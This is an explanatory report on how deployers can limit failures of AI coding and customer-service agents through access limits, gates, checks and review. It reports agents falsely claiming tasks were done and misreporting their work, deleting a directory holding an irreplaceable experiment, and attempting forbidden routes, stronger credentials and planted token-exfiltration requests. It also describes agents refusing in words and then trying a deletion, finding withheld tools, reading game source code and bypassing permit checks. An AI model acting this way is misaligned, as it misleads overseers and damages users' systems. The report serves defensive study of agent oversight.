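# Environmental and process controls for managing failures of AI agents

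## What an agent is and what its deployer can change

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out through a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Companies use agents to write and repair software, answer customers, operate computers and analyse scientific data. The organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer. Most deployers did not build the agent's model and have no practical way to retrain it, but they can decide how large a job to hand over, which systems the agent can reach, what people write down about the job, and who checks the result. Such decisions are environmental and process controls. Researchers have measured their effects mainly on coding and customer-service agents, in 2025 and 2026, so the figures may not hold for agents that draft contracts or run laboratory equipment.

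### One task through the loop

Suppose a developer at an online shop types "add a refund button to the order page" into a coding agent and turns to other work. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, a few facts such as the name of the current folder, and finally the developer's sentence. The software sends this prompt to the model and gets back either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this exchange for OpenAI's coding agent. A tool call is a short piece of structured text, such as a command and the folder to run it in. The software, not the model, executes every tool call. It then adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

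To add the refund button, the model might first request a search for the order page, which returns three file names, and then request the contents of those files. Next it requests an edit that adds the button and a new function that sends a refund request to the shop's payment service. It requests a run of the tests, and one fails because of a misspelled variable. The model receives the error text and requests another edit to fix the spelling, after which the tests pass. It then returns plain text with no tool call, saying that the refund button is in place and all tests pass. *How the agent loop works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traces a similar small repair through four rounds. Larger jobs can take dozens of calls.

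That closing text ends the run, because the loop stops when the model stops requesting tools. Anthropic's software then labels the run "success" to distinguish it from runs that hit a spending cap, used up their permitted rounds or broke off with an error. At that point, nobody has opened the order page, pressed the button and checked for the money. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, says that without a check to run, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself". In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, and found two designs that wrote "success" into their status field whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

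### The harness and the context window

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, context, permissions, memory and checks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness, and divides H into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying and governing the work. The model alone does not determine which actions are permitted, where long-term state is stored or how runs are validated. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test, under which a harness must include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A program that only asks the model to be careful does not qualify. Common usage is looser and includes any software that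 fills this role.

The harness also manages the model's context, which affects what goes wrong later. In Codex, each request to the model stands alone, so the harness resends the instructions, earlier tool calls and their output every time. The context window limits how much it can send. Bolin defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for one call, counting both input and output. In the refund job, the developer's request is only about ten words long, but one long test log can take up thousands of tokens.

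When the history nears the limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. If the developer began by writing that no refund may exceed what the customer paid, a summary made sixty tool calls later might list the edited files and passing tests but omit that rule. The agent would then keep working with no sign that the rule was missing. Anthropic warns deployers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive, and advises them to keep lasting rules in a project file that the harness supplies again with every request. Deployers cannot always check a summary for such losses. Codex's current method returns a compacted history that includes an encrypted item, which the deployer cannot read.

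An agent can also lack context from an earlier session or from another agent's work. A new session starts without the conversation from the previous one. Some harnesses let an agent hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. In Anthropic's software, only the subagent's final message comes back, so the first agent builds on a report of work it hasn't seen.

### Why the deployer takes the model as given

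A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and for most commercial models these stay on the vendor's servers. The deployer's harness sends text to the vendor through an API, an interface between programs, and receives text back. The deployer also controls only part of the prompt. In the setup Bolin describes, the vendor's server decides the order of the prompt's opening items and supplies a system message that takes priority over the deployer's instructions.

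Some vendors publish their models' weights, so a deployer can retrain those models. Retraining requires suitable examples, computing capacity and expertise. The model then needs to be tested again, because a change meant to fix one fault can cause others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites earlier research in which direct edits to models lowered their scores on several benchmarks.

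Waiting for the vendor's next version is cheaper, but the new version can have faults of its own. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI had judged each change in training beneficial, and later suspected that the changes had caused the problem in combination. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. A deployer can often pin a version, which means naming the exact model to use so that it does not change when the vendor updates the default. Pinning also keeps the version's known faults until the vendor retires it, so it seems sensible to prefer controls that do not depend on how one version behaves.

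Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, which come from development and stay the same across uses, and contextual factors, which are the task, the tools and the information available. A deployer can control most of the contextual factors. The division doesn't exactly match what a deployer can change, because system factors include standing instructions and the code around the model, and a company that builds its own agent on a vendor's API writes both.

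Changing a fixed model's surroundings can change its results. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a research system whose designers substantially improved performance on a standard set of software repairs by redesigning the interface between the model and the computer. But a different harness may not help. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in runs from software engineering, computer use and science, recovery from a first mistake depended on the task and the feedback the environment returned, not on which framework ran the agent. Most of those runs came from existing collections, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Still, it gives a deployer reason to look at the task and its feedback before swapping one ready-made harness for another.

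### When a failure is hidden

The refund job can fail in ways that someone notices. It can crash, as when the connection to the vendor drops and the harness returns an error. The model can refuse the request, and the harness records the refusal. The agent can also admit failure by reporting that it found no credentials for the payment service and that the button does nothing yet. Advani calls this last case "honest failure" and includes in it the agent that passes a customer to a human. All of these failures take time, but the developer learns that the job is unfinished.

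Suppose the agent tested its button against a stand-in for the payment service that approves every request. The tests pass, the agent reports in its closing message that the refund button works, the shop releases it, and no customer gets any money. This is a hidden failure, which produces no error message or admission of failure, so work continues as if the task had succeeded. It is also a false success, the narrower case in which the agent reports a task complete when the state of the system shows it is not. In Advani's example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it.

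False success means that an agent's claim doesn't match the actual state, whatever the agent's reasons. This definition is usable because a deployer can query a database more easily than it can establish whether a model "knew" its report was wrong. Applying it still takes some judgement. Advani sorted failed customer-service conversations by the wording of their last message, and had to set some aside because they fitted the pattern of neither a claim nor an admission.

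Some hidden failures involve no false claim of completion. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the job. The benchmark scored the run as solved, which was correct by its own measure. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. Their formal category of "silent" failure covers runs that do not solve the task but end on a step that looks correct, so it would exclude this run, though the broader definition includes it. Security flaws can be hidden in the same way. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a study of agent-written code that passes its tests but is insecure.

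A hidden failure can also occur when no component is broken. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyzes eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system, ends with the case its author found most alarming. Every component in the chain had worked, yet the system sent a user a fluent, punctual message about a crisis that did not exist. The frequency of hidden failures varies widely with the setting.

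### Two kinds of control

An environmental control is a limit set outside the model on what the agent can reach or do. A process control is a rule about how work proceeds, such as how people divide, record and check it. The main options for the refund button are as follows.

| What the deployer changes | Kind of control | Example for the refund button |
|---|---|---|
| Task size | Process | The button and the call to the payment service become two jobs, and someone checks the first before the second starts |
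| Access | Environmental | The agent works on a copy of the shop that holds no live payment credentials |
| Reversibility | Environmental | The harness saves the files and the test database before the agent touches them |
| Records | Process | A document outside the agent's context states who may issue refunds and up to what amount |
| Checks | Process | A test that the agent cannot edit presses the button and reads the payment ledger |
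| Review | Process | A person or a second model examines the change before release |

Process and environmental controls overlap in practice. A rule that every change must pass a test is a process control, and software that blocks the release until the test passes adds an environmental one. A deployer can give the agent most of these rules as written advice or enforce them with software, and the choice affects how well they work.

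An agent's surroundings matter as much as the agent because they affect whether its actions can be undone. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the harness copies each file before the agent edits it, so the developer can restore the earlier version. The harness has no such copy for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployed services. The developer can therefore undo a bad edit to the order page with a few keystrokes, but can't undo a thousand mistaken refunds that way.

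These controls apply ideas that engineers developed for other systems. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for shared computers. One is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit damage from accident or error, so applying it doesn't require assuming that the program is hostile. Another is separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. Both principles apply to an agent that can write the refund code but cannot release it. Saltzer and Schroeder also preferred listing what is allowed to listing what is forbidden, for a reason that applies directly to hidden failures. A mistake in a list of allowed actions tends to block something, which people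 notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

Workplace-safety guidance ranks the ways to control a hazard. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public-health agency, puts removing the hazard first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls that keep the hazard away from people. Work practices and protective equipment come last because they depend on continuing effort by workers and supervisors. OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), from the US workplace-safety regulator, counts machine guards and interlocks as engineering controls and puts warnings one level lower, with training and procedures. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), since superseded, followed a similar order for military equipment and told engineers to avoid using a written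 warning as the only protection against the two most serious classes of hazard. Withholding the live payment credentials removes a hazard in this sense, while a line in the prompt asking the agent not to issue real refunds is closer to a written warning. The ranking is based on experience with people, though, so how reliably a language model follows a written rule should be measured separately.

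## How agent failures stay hidden and spread

### Failed tasks that agents report as done

Counting false successes requires a record of the outcome that does not come from the agent. Advani used tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the company's final database with the correct one. Agents built on eight families of models failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. They claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents failed a little over a fifth of the airline and retail tasks, so about one in ten of all tasks in those two areas ended with a false claim of success.

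The true shares of false successes could be higher, because Advani's wording patterns left 17% of airline failures and 24% of retail failures unclassified. If all of those were false successes, the shares would rise to 62% and 71%. The labels look sound, since a human reader agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200.

How often an agent claims success after failing varies widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the failures Advani read, it tended to reason that an action should have worked without checking the database. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight models, so the spread between them is probably a better guide than any single figure.

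The rate was higher in an older set of runs on AppWorld's simulated apps, where agents claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. These agents used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest. Advani also included only the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and dropped runs that ended with no verdict. Among the remaining failures, agents falsely claimed success more often on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%). They also did so more often in the music app, where most tasks involve reading, than in the shopping app, where a completed task leaves an order or a payment behind.

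### What developers catch in real sessions

In real work, unlike in benchmarks, there is often no known right answer, and only the developer's reaction shows that an agent has failed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 recorded coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers worked with the agent in a code editor, and others used the command line, where people tend to delegate larger jobs. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done, and a second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

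The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of the episodes and misreported its own work in 22.58%, and an episode can count toward both figures. For example, one agent was told to keep a database change minimal but carried out a full migration. Another broken instruction was to mark a task done only after approval. In the misreports, agents said that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed that they had failed. Both percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions.

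Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of agent failure became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent. The share involving faulty code fell, while the shares involving violated instructions and inaccurate self-reports grew. Because episodes became rarer overall, these two kinds of failure did not necessarily become more frequent. The trend for self-reports is weaker than the trend for violated instructions because it is not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions taken separately. Inaccurate self-reports are more common in command-line sessions, so part of the overall rise in their share may come from developers moving to the command line.

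Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation. This is a major limitation because it excludes failures that developers fixed without comment or never found. Their data therefore cannot show how many failures stayed hidden.

The same limit applies to a result that looks reassuring: in 90.50% of episodes, the failure took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Those developers were watching and often stopped the problem early. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%, and the developer had to push back in 91.49%, which nobody would be there to do if the agent were running overnight.

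### False claims in reports of real work

One way around the blind spot is to check reports whether or not anyone complained. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 reports with logs of what the agents had done. They sampled the reports from SWE-chat, a collection of command-line sessions that also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log could support, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims. An unsupported claim may still be true. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish them, and Yang and colleagues caution that the percentage describes their sample and not the whole collection.

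This problem is broader than false success, because an agent can misdescribe work that partly or even fully succeeded. Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work accomplished. In most of the others, it had misreported a count, an action or a test result, credited real work to the wrong place, or given a faulty technical explanation.

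Agents that made false claims had often done real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". But the developer had asked for an update to a pull request (a proposal to merge code) that drew on a different copy of the repository, so the pull request was not updated. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was deployed and healthy. The production service was healthy, but it was still running the previous version. A third agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

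A developer who asked any of these agents for evidence would have received genuine results, such as 225 passing tests, a healthy service or a completed scan, but they would not have established the agent's claim. Once users challenged a claim, resolving it took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. Some much longer cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures don't include errors that nobody caught.

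### How seldom agents notice their own earlier errors

An agent that continues a job has a chance to find its earlier mistakes. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 73 tasks that each extend one feature of a real software project through two to ten stages. The agent keeps the same conversation and code throughout. Hidden tests check each stage, but the agent never learns the result, and nobody undoes a failed stage before the next begins. Across ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% ended with the whole feature working.

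Agents did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. When they did notice it, they often repaired it (34 of 50 stages). Three language models labeled the stages from the agents' logs, and a human reader agreed with their labels on 56 of 60 sampled stages.

The agents' own tests gave them little warning. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but the hidden tests passed in only 52.7% of those stages, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. After a failed stage, the figure dropped to 24.5%. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can repeat the misunderstanding in its test, as the agent in the refund job did when it tested its button against a stand-in that approved everything.

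Agents also finished 367 stages with one of their own tests failing. In 321 of these, the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it started with, but did so in only 23 cases.

Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause. These agents had their earlier work in the same conversation, although the harness sometimes compacted it. Stages with compaction had success rates five or six points lower than comparable stages without it, a much smaller difference than the 47.6-point gap between stages that followed a success and stages that followed a failure.

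### Twenty requests with no feedback

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the largest test of unattended work. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each request, the agent must reproduce a change that the project's developers made. A language model wrote the request from the tests the developers had added, without seeing their code, and models from three families then had to agree that it covered what the tests required. The developers' own code passes every test in the chain, so a correct solution exists.

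The agent receives the first request, edits the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits. A separate program then runs hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. Whether or not the code passes, the next request starts a new conversation with the code as the agent left it. The agent is not told whether it passed or that the requests form a chain. It can read the code and its history, but it has no memory of earlier requests. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models from four companies on all 280 chains, eight times each.

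On average, the models completed 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test after request 20. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest, at 39%. Under this measure, an error doesn't count if the agent happens to repair it before the end. The average falls to 39% if every request must pass when the agent submits it and nothing that worked may break later.

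Within the chains, the models completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 95%, because a request in a chain counts as incomplete while any test from an earlier request is still failing. One early error can therefore make many later requests count as incomplete.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 undid its own correct work. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how the program treats it. Two of them had to register a command even when used alone. The agent wrote them correctly and passed. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. In its new conversation, the agent looked through the project's history, saw that the decorators were only one change old, and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them so that two of the three no longer registered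 anything by themselves. Its own tests and the hidden test for request 9 passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 now failed and were still failing at the end of the chain. Someone who checked only the newly requested behaviour would have approved the change.

Damage of this kind occurred in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues found it much less often, in 7.3% of the runs in which every stage had delivered its new behaviour. The difference may come partly from memory, since their agents could still see the earlier requests. In some earlier BOBA-Bench runs, four of the models worked through each chain in a single conversation and completed 44% to 66% of chains with every request passing, compared with 33% to 36% in new conversations. This is consistent with the memory explanation, but only suggestive, because the two sets of runs used somewhat different procedures.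 Longer chains also contain more earlier work that an agent can break.

### How small failure rates compound

A short calculation explains most of the drop from 95% to 39%. Suppose that an agent with no failures so far has a 4.5% chance of failing the next request. It then has a 95.5% chance of passing, and its chance of passing n requests in a row is 0.955 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.955^n. For 20 requests:

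0.955^20 ≈ 0.398

About 40% of chains would finish without a failure. The 4.5% is the failure rate among chains in which everything earlier has passed, so the estimate holds even if the requests are related. It does assume that the rate stays roughly constant, and Cuadron and Gupta found that it did, at between 3% and 6% depending on the model. The observed figures below are averages over the ten models' first attempts.

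| Requests so far | Calculated share of chains with no failure | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 63% | 64% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 40% | 39% |

The calculation also works for individual models. Claude Opus 5.5 had a failure rate of about 2.8%, which predicts that 57% of its chains would have no failures, and 56% had none.

A developer who reviews single requests from such an agent will find nearly all of them correct, and might reasonably stop checking. But the failure rate would have to fall from 4.5% to about 0.5% per request for nine chains in ten to reach request 20 without a failure. Shortening the chain to two requests has a similar effect, since even at 4.5% an agent gets through both without a failure 91% of the time.

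The 4.5% is an average over chains that vary widely in difficulty. On their first attempts, all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 chains, and all ten failed another 44. If their failures were independent, the expected number of chains of either kind would be below one. Results are therefore likely to be worse than the average in an awkward codebase and better for simple requests.

Some of the measured failures may also come from errors in the benchmark. A language model re-examined the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of 4,787 failures, about one in six, to the hidden tests, but no person checked those labels. If the same proportion applied to first failures, the first-failure rate would be nearer 3.75%, and 47% of chains would finish without a failure. Most of the projects were also small, with a median of about 400 lines of code at the start. Larger systems have more that can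 break, although they may also have more tests of their own.

### Verified and unverified code

The calculation ends at the first failure, so it does not cover later requests. Those might go badly because the agent's earlier code works but is hard to extend, or because the code is easy enough to extend but contains undetected errors. The distinction matters to a deployer because testing can find errors but will not make working code easier to extend.

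Cuadron and Gupta tested the first possibility by letting each agent retry every request until its code passed the hidden tests. The agent then attempted the next request twice, starting once from its own verified code and once from the human developers' code at the same stage of the project. Across eleven models, the success rate on agent code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower than on human code to 0.8 points higher, and averaged one point lower. Only three models did clearly worse on their own code, by three to four points. Verified agent code was therefore nearly as good a base as human code. The test could only use stages that an agent had reached with all tests passing, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest work.

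To test the other possibility, they took cases in which five models had submitted wrong code as complete, and let each agent continue to the next request. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, to avoid counting the old error twice. Depending on the model, the next request failed in 22% to 30% of cases, compared with 4% to 17% after verified work. The difference averaged 18 percentage points.

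Part of that difference arises because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. Three of the models also attempted the same requests on the developers' code, which removes this effect. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed 25.0% of the time on its own unverified code and 5.6% on the developers' code. The rates were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Claude Fable 5, whose gap is small enough to be chance. The error itself therefore seems to add between 9 and 19 percentage points to the failure rate. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code did not help the three models that tried it.

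The refund button shows how one error can cause another. Its code never contacts the real payment service, but the tests pass and the developer moves on. The developer then asks the agent to email customers when their refunds arrive. The agent might write correct code that waits for a confirmation from the payment service, but none ever comes, so no customer gets an email. Or the agent might read the existing code, see that every refund gets instant approval, and take that as the intended design. Customers would then receive emails about money that was never sent. If the developer later asks for a monthly total of refunds, the accounts will be wrong as well.

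Wang and colleagues traced such causal chains in their own runs. Among later stages that failed, errors from earlier stages contributed to the failure in 72.9% and fully explained it in 47.1%. Sometimes the link was direct. When hidden tests could not run because the code lacked a function or other named part they needed, an earlier stage had already required that part in 30.5% of cases.

Inherited errors can do lasting harm even if they don't cause every later failure, because agents rarely remove them. In BOBA-Bench, 12,401 tests failed at some point in the models' first attempts, and only 27% of them ever passed again, usually within a request or two. New failures appeared at 6.6% of requests when the code was clean and at 15.8% when it already contained a failure. (The 6.6% is higher than 4.5% because it includes chains that had failed earlier and recovered.) New errors were also more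 common when there were more old ones. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 96.5% of requests that built on no earlier failures and 78.1% of those that built on three or more. These last comparisons partly reflect difficulty, since chains that collect many errors are likely to be hard ones.

Ordinary coding sessions show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Tang and colleagues found that when a developer pushed back at least once in a session, the next session in the same project also had pushback 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without pushback. An inherited error could explain the difference, but so could a difficult project or a demanding developer.

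How far an error spreads probably depends on how closely the requests are connected. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, every stage extends the same feature. Agents delivered the next stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one, and only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with the whole feature working. BOBA-Bench requests are more loosely linked. Only about 29% of them use something introduced by the previous request, and 21% of the chains that broke were fully working again by the end. When a BOBA-Bench agent repaired its error because of an outside message that verification had failed, the next request failed no more often than it did on verified code.

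## Written rules compared with enforced limits

Developers often write a rule after seeing an agent damage earlier work. Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the failures that Tang and colleagues collected from real coding sessions. That figure doesn't show how often agents followed their instructions, or whether a stronger control would have worked better. Written rules and enforced limits are easier to compare when the rule stays the same and only the way of applying it changes.

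### Three ways to protect one database

Suppose the online shop has a test database and a production database, which holds customers' real orders. The developer wants the agent to build the refund button without touching the production database.

The weakest control is a sentence such as "don't touch the production database" in a rules file, a text file usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness adds to the prompt. The sentence works only if the file stays as the developer wrote it, the harness loads it, and the sentence is still in the context window when the agent chooses a command. The model must also identify that the command reaches the production database, which isn't obvious when a script takes the address from a settings file. It must then interpret "touch" as the developer meant it and prioritise the rule over finishing the task. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), a report on a harness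 for game-playing agents, describes a test campaign in which the agents in all 26 workspaces rewrote their own instruction file to shorten it, mostly by deleting articles and other small words.

A gate is software that inspects each requested action and refuses the forbidden ones. In the shop, it could be a filter in front of the database server that rejects any command that would change the production tables. The gate doesn't depend on the model following the rule. But it works only if every route to the database passes through it, it can recognise a forbidden action from the information it receives, and the agent has no way to edit it or switch it off. The developer's list of forbidden actions must also be right. If it covers commands that delete orders but not commands that change prices, the gate will let an agent change prices.

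The strongest control is an environment that makes the action impossible. For example, if the agent's machine has no network route to the production database and no password for it, nobody has to predict which commands the agent might try. This works only if the agent has no other way in, such as a password in an old backup file or another service that will change the database on request. Unintended access is easy to overlook. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran agents in a closed container, but the test software left access keys for four AI vendors in every agent's environment. One agent printed all four keys, although no agent used another vendor's key.

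The gate and the closed environment are both enforced limits, because they hold whether or not the model follows instructions. They can fail too, but a deployer can test them before the agent starts by attempting the forbidden action and confirming that it fails. Testing a written rule means sampling the model's behaviour, and a good sample still leaves some risk. Suppose that an agent keeps a rule in 999 jobs out of 1,000, and that the jobs are independent. The chance of at least one breach in 1,000 jobs is then:

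1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

That is harmless for a rule about code formatting, but one breach may be too many for a database of real orders.

### One rules file and four agents

In October 2026, Dhuri ran an experiment intended to compare a rules file with a gate. The four coding agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and the open-source harness OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. They worked on small web applications, with three successive tasks in each, and hidden tests checked the results. Claude Code completed all 20 applications, and the others completed about 12 each. The agents worked with no rules file, a 278-word file of coding and security rules, or a neutral file of the same length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri archived the hypotheses and analysis code before the run and switched off the vendors' permission prompts to isolate the effect of the file.

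| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | With the rules file | With the neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek) | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI lost about a third of its score because of one line in the file. The line required callers to supply a key with any operation they might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Other lines instructed the agent to implement exactly what each task specified and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations whose tasks had not mentioned one. The hidden tests followed the wording of the tasks and sent no key, so they failed. In 11 of its 36 steps, the agent reported that it had finished the task and that the tests passed,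 but it had passed only its own tests and failed more than half of the hidden ones.

The size of this fall probably depends on the experiment's design. Each application had only 5 to 12 hidden tests, so one misreading could fail half of them, and the 11 steps came from four applications because later tasks inherited the first mistake. Dhuri also accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible and that a better-written line might have caused no fall. Still, the other three agents read the same line and followed the task. A deployer who changes agents may therefore change a rule's effect even if its wording stays the same.

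Dhuri's test could not have shown that the file improves code quality, because the agents wrote no real bugs of the kinds it checked for, with or without the file.

### How often agents tried to cross a boundary

Three of the agents also faced four temptations. In the first, a service refused a request, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". In the second, the agent's access token (a credential for the service) had expired or did not fit, and the agent could reach a more powerful token and a destructive operation. The third was a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address, and the fourth was a recommendation to install an invented software package. In each test, the rules file contained an extra rule against that temptation. In the first three, a gate in front of a simulated service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

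Agents attempted forbidden requests in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were among the 30 runs of OpenCode with DeepSeek. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in their combined 60 runs. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests.

These results don't show whether the rules file reduces crossings. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script applied the gate to every run with the rules file and every run with no file. Only the 45 runs with the neutral file had no gate. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of those runs, and the service itself refused three of the seven. Each combination of boundary and file type also had only 15 runs, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had required in advance for a verdict. Even a count of zero in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of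 up to 20%.

One researcher built the tasks, wrote the rules file and scored the agents' messages without a second rater. The gate's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person designed the temptations and wrote the list of requests to block.

### Refusals that do not stop the run

An agent can state a rule correctly and then break it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call this safety drift. They gave seven models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. In one task, they asked the models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models refused in words, but four of those went on to use their tools. In one run, the model called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code to delete the record.

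Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a refusal was only text. In their set-up, the model wrote a short plan and then entered the tool loop. A refusal in the plan did not end the run, and the harness kept prompting the model for the next action while the task was unfinished. A deployer can change this without retraining the model by having the harness stop when the model refuses.

Yu and colleagues propose a broader safeguard, a layer of software that compares each tool call with the model's stated intentions and stops the run if they conflict. They tested its scoring code on logs of the drifting runs, not on working agents. In every case, the code flagged the unsafe call before the agent had changed any data. A replay cannot show what an agent would do after a block. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent sent seven requests to a destructive route, and the gate refused each one. The replay also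 gave little information about false alarms, since only one of the four tasks was legitimate.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and each attempted the deletion task only once. The scoring also counted any tool call on that task as a failure, even reading a file. The percentages are therefore mostly of historical interest, but the weakness in the loop does not depend on the model's age.

### Boundaries that were only instructions

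Developers can mistake a written instruction for an enforced limit. Wu built the Kepler harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent must work out. To measure how much the harness contributed, Wu ran the same model on the same games without most of the harness's tools. All six agents in this control group found the missing tools elsewhere on the computer and used them. Wu withdrew the experiment because it had compared the harness with itself, and also withdrew a published claim that the harness's net advantage was roughly zero.

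In an earlier run, an agent had read the source code of the game it was playing and scored a perfect 100. A clean rerun scored 46.91. The invalid run had looked better than honest play because it used fewer actions and made no wrong predictions, and Wu had already cited it as evidence that the harness worked. The failure did not require bad intent, and Wu compares the agent to a competent engineer looking around an unfamiliar folder.

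Wu concluded that in both cases the control had been "an instruction and a file-placement policy rather than a boundary". Moving the files was not enough, because the agents could still read the rest of the disk. A valid control group would need an enforced block on access to the tools, the earlier solutions and the game code, plus a test confirming that the block works. Wu had not yet completed such an experiment, so the harness's contribution remained unmeasured.

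*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a similar case involving an app for live-music fans. Every proposed change to the app needed a permit, a file that described the scope and risk of the change and pointed to test evidence. The rules file included an instruction to agents not to treat the permit as optional. A check on the server failed changes without a permit, but the check meant to catch them before upload ran only where someone had installed it, and installing it was not part of the agents' tasks. By Meiklejohn's count, agents skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times.

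After each failure, Meiklejohn approved another fix, usually written by Claude. Some fixes added a sentence to the rules file, some added an optional script, and some patched earlier fixes. Each looked like progress in review. This account shows how a control can appear mandatory in the documentation but be optional in practice, though it comes from one developer and has no comparison group.

### Turning written rules into checks

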